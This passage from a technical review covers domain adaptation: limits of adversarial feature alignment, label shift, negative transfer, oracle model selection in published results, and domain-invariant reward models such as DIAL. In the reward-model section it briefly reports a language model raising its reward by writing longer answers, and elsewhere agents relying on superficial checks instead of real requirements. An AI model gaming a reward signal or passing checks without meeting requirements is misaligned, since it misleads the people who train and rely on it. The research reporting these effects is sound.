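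Domain-adversarial training is bound to cause errors when label proportions differ between domains. Suppose that 90% of film reviews and 50% of car reviews are favourable, and an encoder produces the same distribution of features for both. A classifier that uses those features must label the same share of reviews favourable in each domain. If that share is 90%, it is wrong about at least 40% of the car reviews, and if it is 50%, it is wrong about at least 40% of the film reviews. For any share in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.

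Zhao and colleagues proved a general inequality that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. One compares the two domains' label proportions, and the other compares their features. The inequality applies whenever the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. It means that if the domains have different label proportions, making their features more alike raises the minimum total error.

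For the film and car reviews, d_labels is about 0.38, so perfect alignment implies a total error of at least 7%. The simpler argument above gives a minimum of 40%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their inequality is not the tightest possible. In their counterexample, half the labels in each domain are 1, so the inequality gives a minimum of zero, but the actual total error is 1. Alignment can therefore fail even when the label proportions are equal.

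The inequality does not constrain a reward model that classifies pairs, because the order of responses within a pair is arbitrary, so d_labels can be zero. The counterexample does not depend on label proportions, so it still applies to reward models, including those that researchers have since trained with an adversarial loss.

Experiments on images of digits agree with the theory. Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy rose in under ten iterations and then gradually fell, even though source accuracy kept improving. Without target labels, a developer would not know when to stop training.

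Johansson and colleagues used handwritten digits for both domains and removed more and more of the ten digits from the target. Every digit left in the target also occurred in the source, so an unadapted network should have done well, but the adversarial network got steadily worse. When they froze its encoder and trained a new classifier on target labels, the result did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had evidently kept the information needed to recognise the digits. Alignment had probably moved some target digits into regions that the source classifier assigned to other digits, and even a small labelled sample might have been enough to correct this.

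### Aligning classes instead of whole domains

One remedy is to align each class separately, so that favourable film reviews look like favourable car reviews, and unfavourable ones like unfavourable ones. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, named this condition *generalized label shift*. The features Z satisfy it if

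P_source(Z | Y = y) = P_target(Z | Y = y) for every label y

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is rarely realistic. Generalized label shift only assumes that an encoder can map the inputs to representations for which this is true. If it holds, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate of the worst class, even when the class proportions differ between domains.

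Aligning classes is hard because it requires knowing which target examples belong to which class. *Conditional* adversarial training uses the task classifier's predictions in place of true labels, giving them to the domain classifier along with the features. This can help only if many of the target predictions are already right, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the minimum error from unequal class proportions still applies.

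Their own method estimates the target proportions and reweights the source to match. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced reviews labels 90% of favourable source reviews as favourable, along with 20% of unfavourable ones. On the target, it labels 83% of reviews as favourable. If the true share of favourable target reviews is q, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.83, which gives q = 0.9. Each favourable source review then gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 in the alignment, and each unfavourable one a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the classifier's confusion matrix.

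The calculation assumes that the classifier makes each kind of error as often on the target as on the source. The method also assumes that each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and that this region is the same in both domains. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample violates this second assumption. Reweighting corrects for unequal label proportions, but the proportions there are equal, so every weight is 1 and the reweighted method, like the original, does not prevent the labels from being reversed.

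The next table shows target accuracy, in percent, on several image datasets. To make the unbalanced versions, Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the source images from half the classes.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Adversarial | Reweighted, estimated proportions | Reweighted, true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
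| Synthetic to real objects | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Synthetic to real objects, unbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Household objects, unbalanced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training lost much of its benefit on the unbalanced data, and reweighting recovered most of what was lost. However, every figure is the best target accuracy reached at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported the best accuracy to be fair to the original method, whose accuracy falls as training continues, but identifying the best point requires target labels.

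*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a later and much larger comparison, was less favourable. It covered more than 30,000 models, trained with 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target, many of them created by changing the proportions of target labels. Most of the 14 underlying datasets contain images, and one, on detecting toxic comments, contains text. The methods, including self-training and adversarial ones, often beat a source-only model when label proportions stayed the same but tended to do worse than it when the proportions changed severely. Several methods designed for unequal proportions, including the reweighted form of conditional adversarial training, also often failed to beat the source-only model.

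Garg and colleagues got better results from two corrections that work with almost any method. During training, they drew equal numbers of examples from each source class and from each predicted target class. Afterwards, they multiplied the classifier's probability for each class by that class's estimated share of the target data and rescaled the results to sum to 1. For example, if the classifier gives a review a 60% chance of being favourable, and 90% of target reviews are favourable, the corrected chance is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 93%. These corrections often added 2 to 10 points when the class proportions had changed a lot, but made almost no difference otherwise.

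Johansson and colleagues questioned whether the features need identical distributions. A source-trained classifier can work if the source contains examples of everything in the target, even in quite different proportions. They proposed a bound that penalises only target features that are rare in the source. The bound still includes an unobservable term for information lost in encoding.

### A definition of negative transfer

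According to Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, the first study of source data doing harm dates from 2005. The idea long remained informal. A definition came from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data, T the target data (labelled and unlabelled), and R the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs if

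R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The difference between the two sides is the *negative transfer gap*, which is positive when the source does harm.

The definition uses the same algorithm, A, on both sides of the comparison. If it compared the best algorithm that has source data with the best one that doesn't, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm can ignore the source. If it compared A with the best target-only algorithm, a poor algorithm would count as a case of negative transfer even if it ignored the source.

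Unsupervised adaptation almost never meets this definition. With no target labels, A(∅, T) can do little better than guess, so nearly any source data helps. Researchers also use "negative transfer" to describe an adapted model doing worse than an unadapted one trained on the same source. Examples include BERT's loss of two points from adversarial training and the autoencoder's collapse on Barnes and colleagues' tweets. This second kind is a failure of the adaptation method, not evidence against the source data. A developer needs target labels to detect either kind, as Zhang and colleagues note for the negative transfer gap.

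### When source data does harm

According to Wang and colleagues, whether negative transfer occurs depends on the algorithm, the divergence between the domains' joint distributions of inputs and labels, and the amount of labelled target data. Labelled target data has opposite effects on the risk of negative transfer, because it makes the target-only model a stronger baseline but also lets the algorithm identify which parts of the source are relevant.

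They tested this on pictures of office objects, using images from Amazon as the source and photographs from a good camera as the target. To increase the divergence between the two, they distorted a share of the source images and gave random labels to an independently chosen share of the same size. The table shows the negative transfer gap for adversarial training in percentage points of accuracy. A positive gap means that the source data did harm.

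| Target training images with labels | Source unaltered | 30% altered | 70% altered | 90% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

When half the target images were labelled, even the unaltered source data hurt performance. This agrees with Ben-David and colleagues' calculation that source data stops being useful once there are enough target labels.

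Changed labels seem to matter more than changed inputs. On an easier pair of domains with 30% of the target images labelled, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 8.2 points after altering 90% of the images and 90% of the labels. When they distorted every source image but left the labels correct, the gap was −6.5, so the source still helped. But the altered labels were random, and none of these experiments tested the systematic disagreement between two groups of annotators who follow different rules.

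The gap also depended on the algorithm. In a comparison over eight image tasks, two methods that match simple feature statistics had average gaps close to zero, while adversarial training had a gap of 3.0 points and a stronger adversarial method had one of 4.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods that match domains better also do more damage when the domains should not match. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues instead argue that methods that do not try to reduce the divergence are more likely to cause negative transfer. The theory and the experiments on unequal label proportions support Wang and colleagues' view.

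Wang and colleagues also proposed a filter, the *discriminator gate*. A domain classifier takes each example's features together with its label and estimates the probability D that the combination came from the target. Each source example gets the weight D / (1 − D) in training. An example that looks equally typical of both domains has a D of 0.5 and a weight of 1, while one with a D of 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. In theory, this weight equals the combination's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

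In the 16 conditions of the table above, the gate reduced the number of positive gaps from nine to one. Over the eight tasks, it raised the average accuracy of adversarial training from 47.0% to 57.4%. But without target labels it made almost no difference, as one would expect, because the gate can't learn which labels are typical of the target. It also fell well short of perfect filtering when most of the source was good. With 30% of the source altered and 10% of the target labelled, the gated network scored 60.7%, compared with 85.4% for a network trained without the altered examples.

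A similar gate for preference data would give less weight to source comparisons whose labels the target annotators would probably disagree with. It would need labelled comparisons from those annotators, however, and Wang and colleagues' evidence comes only from images.

### Measured cases in language models

Multilingual models allow a comparison very close to Wang and colleagues' definition. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a given target language, they trained one model on that language alone and another on an equal mixture of it and a second language. They then compared how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each needed to predict the target language equally well:

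transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model / tokens for the monolingual model)

The monolingual model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the second language has neither helped nor harmed, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5, indicating harm, if it needs 105 billion.

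Harm was common, with average scores of −0.39 for pairs of languages with different scripts and −0.23 even for pairs that share a script. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language in the comparison. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the other scores from related measurements, so individual scores deserve some caution.

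Adding more languages also tends to make a model worse at each one, an effect known as the *curse of multilinguality*. Longpre and colleagues found that the decline was smaller in larger models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the effect to limited capacity and to mixtures that give too much influence to languages with low-quality data, rather than to the number of languages as such. These findings suggest that much of the interference comes from languages competing for limited capacity, which adding parameters can relieve, though it cannot resolve a disagreement about labels.

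Fine-tuning a finished model on one language is usually safer. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) trained models on a task in one language and tested them on the same task in others. The average effect was positive, but scores fell by at least one percentage point in 7.1% of cases. Transfer harmed Hindi somewhat more often than Italian, although both benefited on average. Medium-sized models had slightly more losses than small or large ones, so losses did not fall steadily with size.

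Changing the task is riskier. In *intermediate-task training*, a developer fine-tunes a model on one labelled task before moving on to the target task, hoping that some of the skill carries over. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined a related case, in which a model is fine-tuned on one task and then tested, without further training, on a very different one, as with sentiment analysis and translation. In all three models tested, performance on the second task tended to drop more when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning adapts those components to the first task and makes them less suited to the second.

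Negative transfer can also happen without training. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents written memories of work in other domains, which lowered their scores on some benchmarks. The study examined problems that an agent had solved without memories but failed with them. Some memories resembled the new problem only on the surface and led the agent to false assumptions. Others encouraged the agent to rely on superficial checks instead of the actual requirements, or to follow habits that had worked elsewhere but broke the rules of the new task.

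Detectors of false statements provide a real case that resembles Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise from a language model's internal activity when it was making something up. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. The average over five language models was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually ranked true answers above false ones. Reversing its output would have raised the score to 0.790, slightly above the average within a domain, so the activity did carry information about falsehood. This is one of the most extreme results among many pairs of domains, so chance may have exaggerated it. Detecting the reversal would have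 required labelled answers to moral questions.

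## How adaptation methods were evaluated: an audit of published results

Adversarial training requires choosing a penalty strength and a stopping point, and either choice can determine whether adaptation helps or harms. Developers normally make such choices by comparing accuracy on held-out labelled examples, but unsupervised adaptation by definition uses no labels from the target domain. Many researchers used target labels to make these choices anyway. Their results show what adaptation can achieve with ideal settings, which may be well above what a developer without target labels would get.

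### Why source labels are a poor substitute

*Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) describes a network with two settings that control how much it learns from unlabelled target reviews. Tuning them for accuracy on source reviews would probably set both to zero, because target reviews don't help a model classify source reviews. The researchers instead tuned them on target labels for one pair of domains and reused the values for the other pairs. This is a reasonable compromise, but it requires labels from a second target domain.

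*Oracle validation* was more common. It means choosing the settings and the *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) that score best on the target labels. This raises published scores partly through luck. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 84.5% on 500 test images. Real checkpoints share many errors, so the effect is smaller. Using target labels also helps researchers avoid checkpoints where adaptation has gone wrong, which a developer without those labels may be unable to recognise.

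### Published descriptions and released code

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, audited 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, focusing on image classification. Official code was available for 35 of them. According to that code, 30 papers used full oracle validation to choose models, three used target labels in some other way, and only two used no target labels.

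Only 11 of the 35 papers named a selection method, and the released code matched the description in two of those. Six named a label-free method, such as the reverse validation that Ganin and colleagues used for reviews. The code for five of these six used the oracle, and the sixth used the model's confidence on target images. Released code is not always the code that produced the published results, so the mismatches don't prove that all the descriptions were false. But untidy code alone probably wouldn't explain why the mismatched code used the oracle so consistently.

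### Running the algorithms again

Musgrave and colleagues then re-ran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfers between image domains, trying 100 random settings for each algorithm on each transfer. They used oracle validation here too, to show each algorithm at its best. The table compares the best algorithms with two baselines on Office31 (pictures of office objects) and OfficeHome (household and office objects in photographs, artwork and clip art). Each figure is the largest lead on any one transfer, in percentage points.

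| Lead of the best algorithms | Published in 2021 | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Office31, over the source-only baseline | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office31, over domain-adversarial training | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| OfficeHome, over the source-only baseline | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| OfficeHome, over domain-adversarial training | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Researchers rarely re-implement older methods, so published baselines may rest on a few early attempts with little tuning. When domain-adversarial training was re-run with the same tuning as its successors, it averaged 86.7% on Office31, only 2 points below the best algorithm. The re-run also used less training data and tested on images the models had never seen, which may explain some of the difference from published figures.

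Some algorithms did worse than no adaptation, even with the oracle choosing their settings. On Office31, the source-only baseline averaged 81.3%, while ADDA, an adversarial method, averaged 76.2%. On OfficeHome, seven algorithms fell below the baseline. Rankings also changed across datasets. STAR, a method that compares the predictions of several classifiers, came last on OfficeHome but raised accuracy from 57.7% to 95.0% on a transfer between two sets of handwritten digits.

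Selecting models without labels reduced accuracy more than choosing the wrong algorithm did. Musgrave and colleagues tried *information maximisation*, which favours models whose predictions are individually confident but spread over all the classes. They also tried *deep embedded validation*, introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019). This method measures error on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the target. On the six Office31 transfers, the models chosen by information maximisation were on average 12 points less accurate than the best available, and those chosen by deep embedded validation were 15 points less accurate. The best algorithm was only 7.4 points more accurate than the source-only baseline.

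Oracle validation can be unfair even when every method uses it, because some methods depend on it more than others. When information maximisation selected the settings and checkpoint within each algorithm, the loss relative to the oracle ranged from 1.2 points for one algorithm to 10.5 for another. Differences this large could easily change which algorithm performs best.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion about *domain generalisation*, where the developer has several labelled source domains but no target data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. Plain training on the pooled source data matched or beat the specialised algorithms, and on OfficeHome it averaged 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best published method. Over all the datasets, plain training averaged 68.9% when models were selected with the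 oracle, 67.0% when they were selected with held-out source examples, and 63.8% when they were selected by holding out one source domain at a time. Better base networks may reduce the value of adaptation further. *UDA-Bench* (2024) found that its benefits shrink as the networks improve, as happened when BERT replaced word lists in sentiment classification.

### Evidence from language research

The audit and both of these studies are about images. Nobody seems to have compared code with published descriptions in the same way for NLP adaptation, although there is good evidence that methods were tested narrowly and some evidence that target labels were used for selection.

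Ramponi and Plank tabulated which neural adaptation methods had been tested on which of eight language tasks. Sentiment analysis was the most common task, and researchers had rarely tested a method on several tasks. A good result on one task may not carry over to another. In *Domain Adaptation from Scratch* (2022), domain-adversarial training raised the average score for sentiment analysis from 75.4 to 77.9 but lowered it from 39.4 to 38.2 for named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations in text).

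Research on moving models between languages comes closest to an audit. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (2020) pointed out that researchers had used parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) to tune supposedly unsupervised methods. *Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data* (2023) lists four studies that did so. The 2020 paper also argued that developing a method without any parallel text is unrealistic, and recommended criteria that need no labels for routine tuning.

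When they have no labels in the target language, researchers usually train on English and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out English. *Don't Use English Dev* (2020) found this to be about as good as choosing at random. The choice matters because checkpoints differ a lot in how well they transfer. In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), 60 versions of a multilingual BERT, all trained to recognise names in English, had F1 scores on Spanish from about 70 to 78.

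*Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) compared ways of choosing checkpoints for models that write text. Checkpoints chosen on English data scored 3.2 ROUGE-L points lower on one task, and 4.9 lower on another, than those chosen on target-language data. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text. Choosing the checkpoint whose internal features differed most between English and the target language worked better than choosing on English data. Methods that learn domain-invariant representations try to make these features alike, so that goal doesn't suit every task.

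Sentiment research still follows some older practices. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) trains on Yelp and Amazon reviews and takes its unlabelled target text from the same examples it later uses for testing. The researchers describe this reuse as standard practice and warn that their results do not show how well the methods perform on unseen text.

### Label-free selection since the audit

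A *validator* is a score for selecting models without labels. The simplest is the model's confidence on target examples, but a model that confidently puts every example in the same class gets a perfect score. In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed *soft neighbourhood density*, which is high when the model's outputs for each target example closely resemble those for many others. They reported nearly optimal selection in 80% of cases. They warned that a model with the same output for every example would also score very high, but expected good source accuracy to rule such models out.

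In Musgrave and colleagues' tests, soft neighbourhood density selected a model with 3.2% accuracy on every Office31 transfer, even after they had discarded models with poor source accuracy. That is the score for assigning every image to the same one of the 31 classes. The validator also came last in a follow-up with a million checkpoints, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022). Source accuracy was the best validator on average for six of the ten algorithms in that study.

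Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, had more success with V-measure, which checks how well the model's predicted classes match clusters in the target data. Paired with a suitable algorithm, it closed about 70% of the gap between the source-only baseline (63.5%) and the oracle (72.4%). But V-measure was the best of 15 validators, and finding out which was best required target labels. When the source data was unavailable during adaptation, many validators selected adapted models that were worse than the unadapted one, even though it was among the candidates.

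The evidence from 2026 is no more encouraging. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used ten algorithms to train over 80,000 checkpoints on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, and tested 13 validators. The table gives average accuracy over 11 transfers, with positive and negative cases weighted equally.

| How they selected the model | Accuracy (%) |
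|---|---|
| Best validator for each transfer, identified with target labels | 78.2 |
| Averaging the predictions of all the validators' choices | 78.0 |
| Best score on a small labelled sample (25 brain scans, or 5% of the other validation sets) | 79.5 |
| Oracle | 84.5 |

Luck probably accounts for some of the oracle's lead, because it selected models on the same images used for their final scores, and each brain-scan transfer had only about 100 of these. However, the largest gap, 10.6 points, was on chest X-rays, which had far more data. A developer would also do worse than the first row suggests, since no validator was reliable across all the transfers. Choosing between algorithms was especially hard. On one transfer, source error ranked a single algorithm's checkpoints fairly well (its correlation with target accuracy was 0.57), but the correlation was −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues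 pooled the leading checkpoints of all the algorithms.

The small labelled sample did better on average than the best validator. Musgrave and colleagues argue that any target labels should be used for training instead, but neither study compares training on the labels with using them to choose a model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which target examples to label.

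None of the validators described here could distinguish the correct encoder from the reversed one in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, because the two make equally confident, balanced and well-clustered predictions on the target. Better validators of this kind would have the same limit.

Reporting practice has improved in places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm should specify how to select its settings and should label oracle results as such. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) labels its oracle results and warns against using them to compare algorithms. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended label-free validation to other kinds of data, including text. But *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that all the rival methods in its comparison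 had reported their best target accuracy.

### What reward-model leaderboards predict

A reward-model leaderboard ranks models by how often they score the better response highest on a fixed set of prompts. The most widely used is RewardBench, from 2024. Developers have labels for the benchmark's prompts and responses, but these may differ from the ones the reward model will score in use. A leaderboard position is therefore more like source accuracy than an oracle score.

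In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a score predicts. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and in most areas the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. They first used 113 reward models for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model selects one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven tasks. That is high, but a high correlation is easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality, as these did.

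Results differed under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the training setup. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models, such as Llama Instruct, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. In those cases, even some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. Musgrave and colleagues had found much the same with source accuracy, where a low score meant poor target accuracy but a high score did not ensure that it was good.

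Other studies find that leaderboard scores poorly predict the results of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of general chat ability. How easily the language model could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a small reward model, for example, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which deals with individual users' preferences, reports that two existing benchmarks had rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with results after PPO. The paper's own benchmark reached 0.37, which is better but still low.

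*R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with results after training at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On the first benchmark, the models' accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. A stricter score that also took account of the reasons correlated at 0.95 on the same benchmark, which is promising but needs testing on other sets of models.

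Reward modelling also relies on a few benchmarks, as domain adaptation does. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. A single ranking can also hide particular faults. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared 24 models and found that those with high RewardBench scores were better at recognising safe and ethical responses. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, however, a higher score was not associated with less gender or occupational stereotyping.

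Even studies that check leaderboards can overstate performance in the same way as the oracle. Malik and colleagues report PPO figures for the best checkpoint over a range of settings, so a developer who trained once with ordinary settings might do worse.

Reward-model developers have the advantage that they can usually pay for some labels in the target domain. With 400 comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points, which is small enough to reject a reward model that is 10 points worse but too large to rank the best few. The comparisons also cover only the responses that annotators saw, and reinforcement learning will produce different ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading that reward model.

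## A domain-invariant reward model: the DIAL experiments

A developer who cannot get any comparisons from a new domain can usually still collect prompts and responses from it. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) used such unlabelled text to apply adversarial training to reward models, a method they call DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). It rests on the premise that human preferences express concepts that do not depend on the domain, so a reward model that ignores domain-specific features should score responses correctly anywhere. DIAL did better than an unadapted reward model in all four main tests, but in three of them the premise is true by construction.

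### Two heads on one language model

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, a small open language model, and removes the final layer, which predicts the next word. The rest of the model turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. DIAL adds two parts, called heads, that take the embedding as input. The reward head is a single linear layer that outputs the response's score. The critic head is a small network used only to measure how far apart the source and target embeddings are.

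Ganin and colleagues had measured the gap between source and target embeddings with a domain classifier. DIAL uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with source texts at 0 and 1 and target texts at 3 and 4. Moving each source text by 3 matches the two sets with the least work, so the distance is 3. If training brings the target texts to 2 and 3, the distance falls to 2. A domain classifier could separate the two sets perfectly both before and after, so its error rate would not show the progress.

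An equivalent definition makes the distance something a network can learn:

W₁(source, target) = max over f of [average f(source) − average f(target)]

Here f can be any function whose output changes by at most 1 when its input moves by 1. In the first example, f(z) = −z gives −0.5 + 3.5 = 3. The critic serves as f. Without a limit on its slope, it could output −10z and inflate the distance to 30. DIAL therefore adds a gradient penalty, (‖∇f‖ − 1)², which grows as the slope moves away from 1.

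Training alternates between two kinds of update. The first freezes the language model and trains the critic to widen the gap between its average scores for source and target responses as far as the penalty allows. The second freezes the critic and trains the language model to shrink that gap, while also training the language model and the reward head with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on labelled source pairs. The critic needs no target labels because it scores each response individually, whether preferred or rejected.

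Most of this comes from a method for classifiers that Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017) presented in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. On the Amazon reviews, their average accuracy was 77.8% without adaptation, 80.7% with a domain classifier and 82.4% with the Wasserstein distance. Matching only the covariances of the features gave 82.2%, so the Wasserstein distance may not be essential. Shen and colleagues searched over settings and reported each method's best results, which probably inflates all the adapted figures.

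### Four transfers

The first test used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. Each forum supplied 13,000 to 20,000 English comparisons for training, and a translation model produced the Korean, Thai and Chinese versions used as targets. For the second test, a larger language model rewrote the English posts in formal, correct prose. The rewritten posts were the source, and the originals, with their slang and misspellings, were the target.

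The third test used ten labelled comparisons from CValues, a safety dataset, as the source and 130,000 unlabelled comparisons from the same dataset as the target. In the fourth, the reward model learned from ratings of 10- to 100-word fragments of student essays and then scored whole essays of 200 to 600 words.

The table gives averages over forums, languages and samples. The first three rows are accuracies in percent, and the last row is the correlation between the reward model's scores and human scores. "Language modelling" is a version of Karouzos and colleagues' method, in which the model also learns to predict the next word of target text. The last column is DIAL's gain divided by the gap between the source-only baseline and the ceiling.

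| Transfer | Source only | Language modelling | DIAL | Target-trained ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to three languages | 62.1 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | All |
| Formal to original posts | 67.1 | 64.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 57% |
| Ten examples to full dataset | 84.5 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 49% |
| Fragments to essays | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

DIAL improved on the source-only baseline for eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. In the ninth, simple explanations in Chinese, the baseline had already reached the ceiling set by a reward model trained on both the English and the translated labels. That ceiling averaged just 67.9%, and DIAL closed only about 70% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Reward models trained and tested on the original English posts averaged 72.7%, so translation, or the small model's weaker grasp of the other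 languages, lowered accuracy even with target labels.

Ordinary language modelling on target text did worse than no adaptation in three of the four tests, although it had helped with product reviews. Wu and Choudhury suggest that it didn't help with the Reddit posts because pretraining had already covered noisy internet text. *GRAM* (2025) had more success with raw text by pretraining a reward model on unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on preferences. Accuracy in the target domain was 56.5% without this pretraining, 67.4% when the pretraining data excluded that domain, and 74.7% when it included it.

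The ten-example result ranged from 85% to 97%, depending on the sample. A ceiling of 99.9% is very high for preference data and suggests that this dataset, unlike most, has a simple cue that separates safe responses from unsafe ones. If so, the unlabelled responses would fall into two clusters, and ten labels could be enough to identify which is which.

For essays, DIAL's advantage over other methods nearly disappears. Its correlation of 0.577 is within the run-to-run variation of language modelling, which reached 0.567. Another baseline, which trains the model to generate the preferred source responses as well as to score them, also reached 0.567 without using any target text. When Wu and Choudhury measured rank correlation instead, this baseline beat DIAL by 0.562 to 0.556.

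### Where the target labels came from

The translation model converted the text into Korean, and each pair kept its English label. No Korean speaker judged the answers. The formal posts likewise kept the labels of the original posts. In the ten-example test, source and target are the same dataset. Concept shift therefore could not lower the scores in any of these three tests, because the target labels follow the same rule as the source labels by construction.

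The first two tests were also favourable because the unlabelled target texts were versions of the source texts. The Korean training set therefore contained the same legal questions and answers as the English one, in the same proportions. DIAL did not use the pairing, but the correct alignment, which matched each text with its translation, would have brought the distance close to zero. Actual Korean users would ask about tenancy deposits and military service under Korean law. If their questions differ from American ones, the alignment with the smallest distance may not preserve the preferences.

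The essay test has no such guarantee, because the fragments and the essays come from two separate competitions with their own ratings. A fragment can be an effective piece of evidence in a badly organised essay, so the rule for a good fragment may differ from the rule for a good essay. This test also had the largest remaining gap, at 82%. Wu and Choudhury attribute the gap to the difficulty of aligning texts that differ so much in length and complexity, but their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a difference between the two rules.

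A reward model trained on both sets of labels scored 0.860 on essays, about the same as one trained on essays alone. This doesn't show that a single rule fits both fragments and essays, because a model can tell them apart by length and apply a different rule to each. Alignment is meant to remove the information that distinguishes them, which is how an encoder can raise the joint error λ*.

### A theorem without the joint error

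Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a bound on the target error of a reward model r:

target error ≤ source error + ½ K W₁

The error here is the average of σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred)), which is near 0 when the model ranks pairs correctly by a wide margin and near 1 when it ranks them wrongly by a wide margin. K is the maximum rate at which the score changes with the response, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target responses. DIAL minimises a quantity corresponding to each term on the right.

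Wu and Choudhury's bound omits the joint error λ* that appears in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. They assume that one true reward function determines the preferences in both domains, which rules out concept shift. Shen and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about labels but keep the joint error in their bound, because models of the chosen kind may be unable to represent the true rule.

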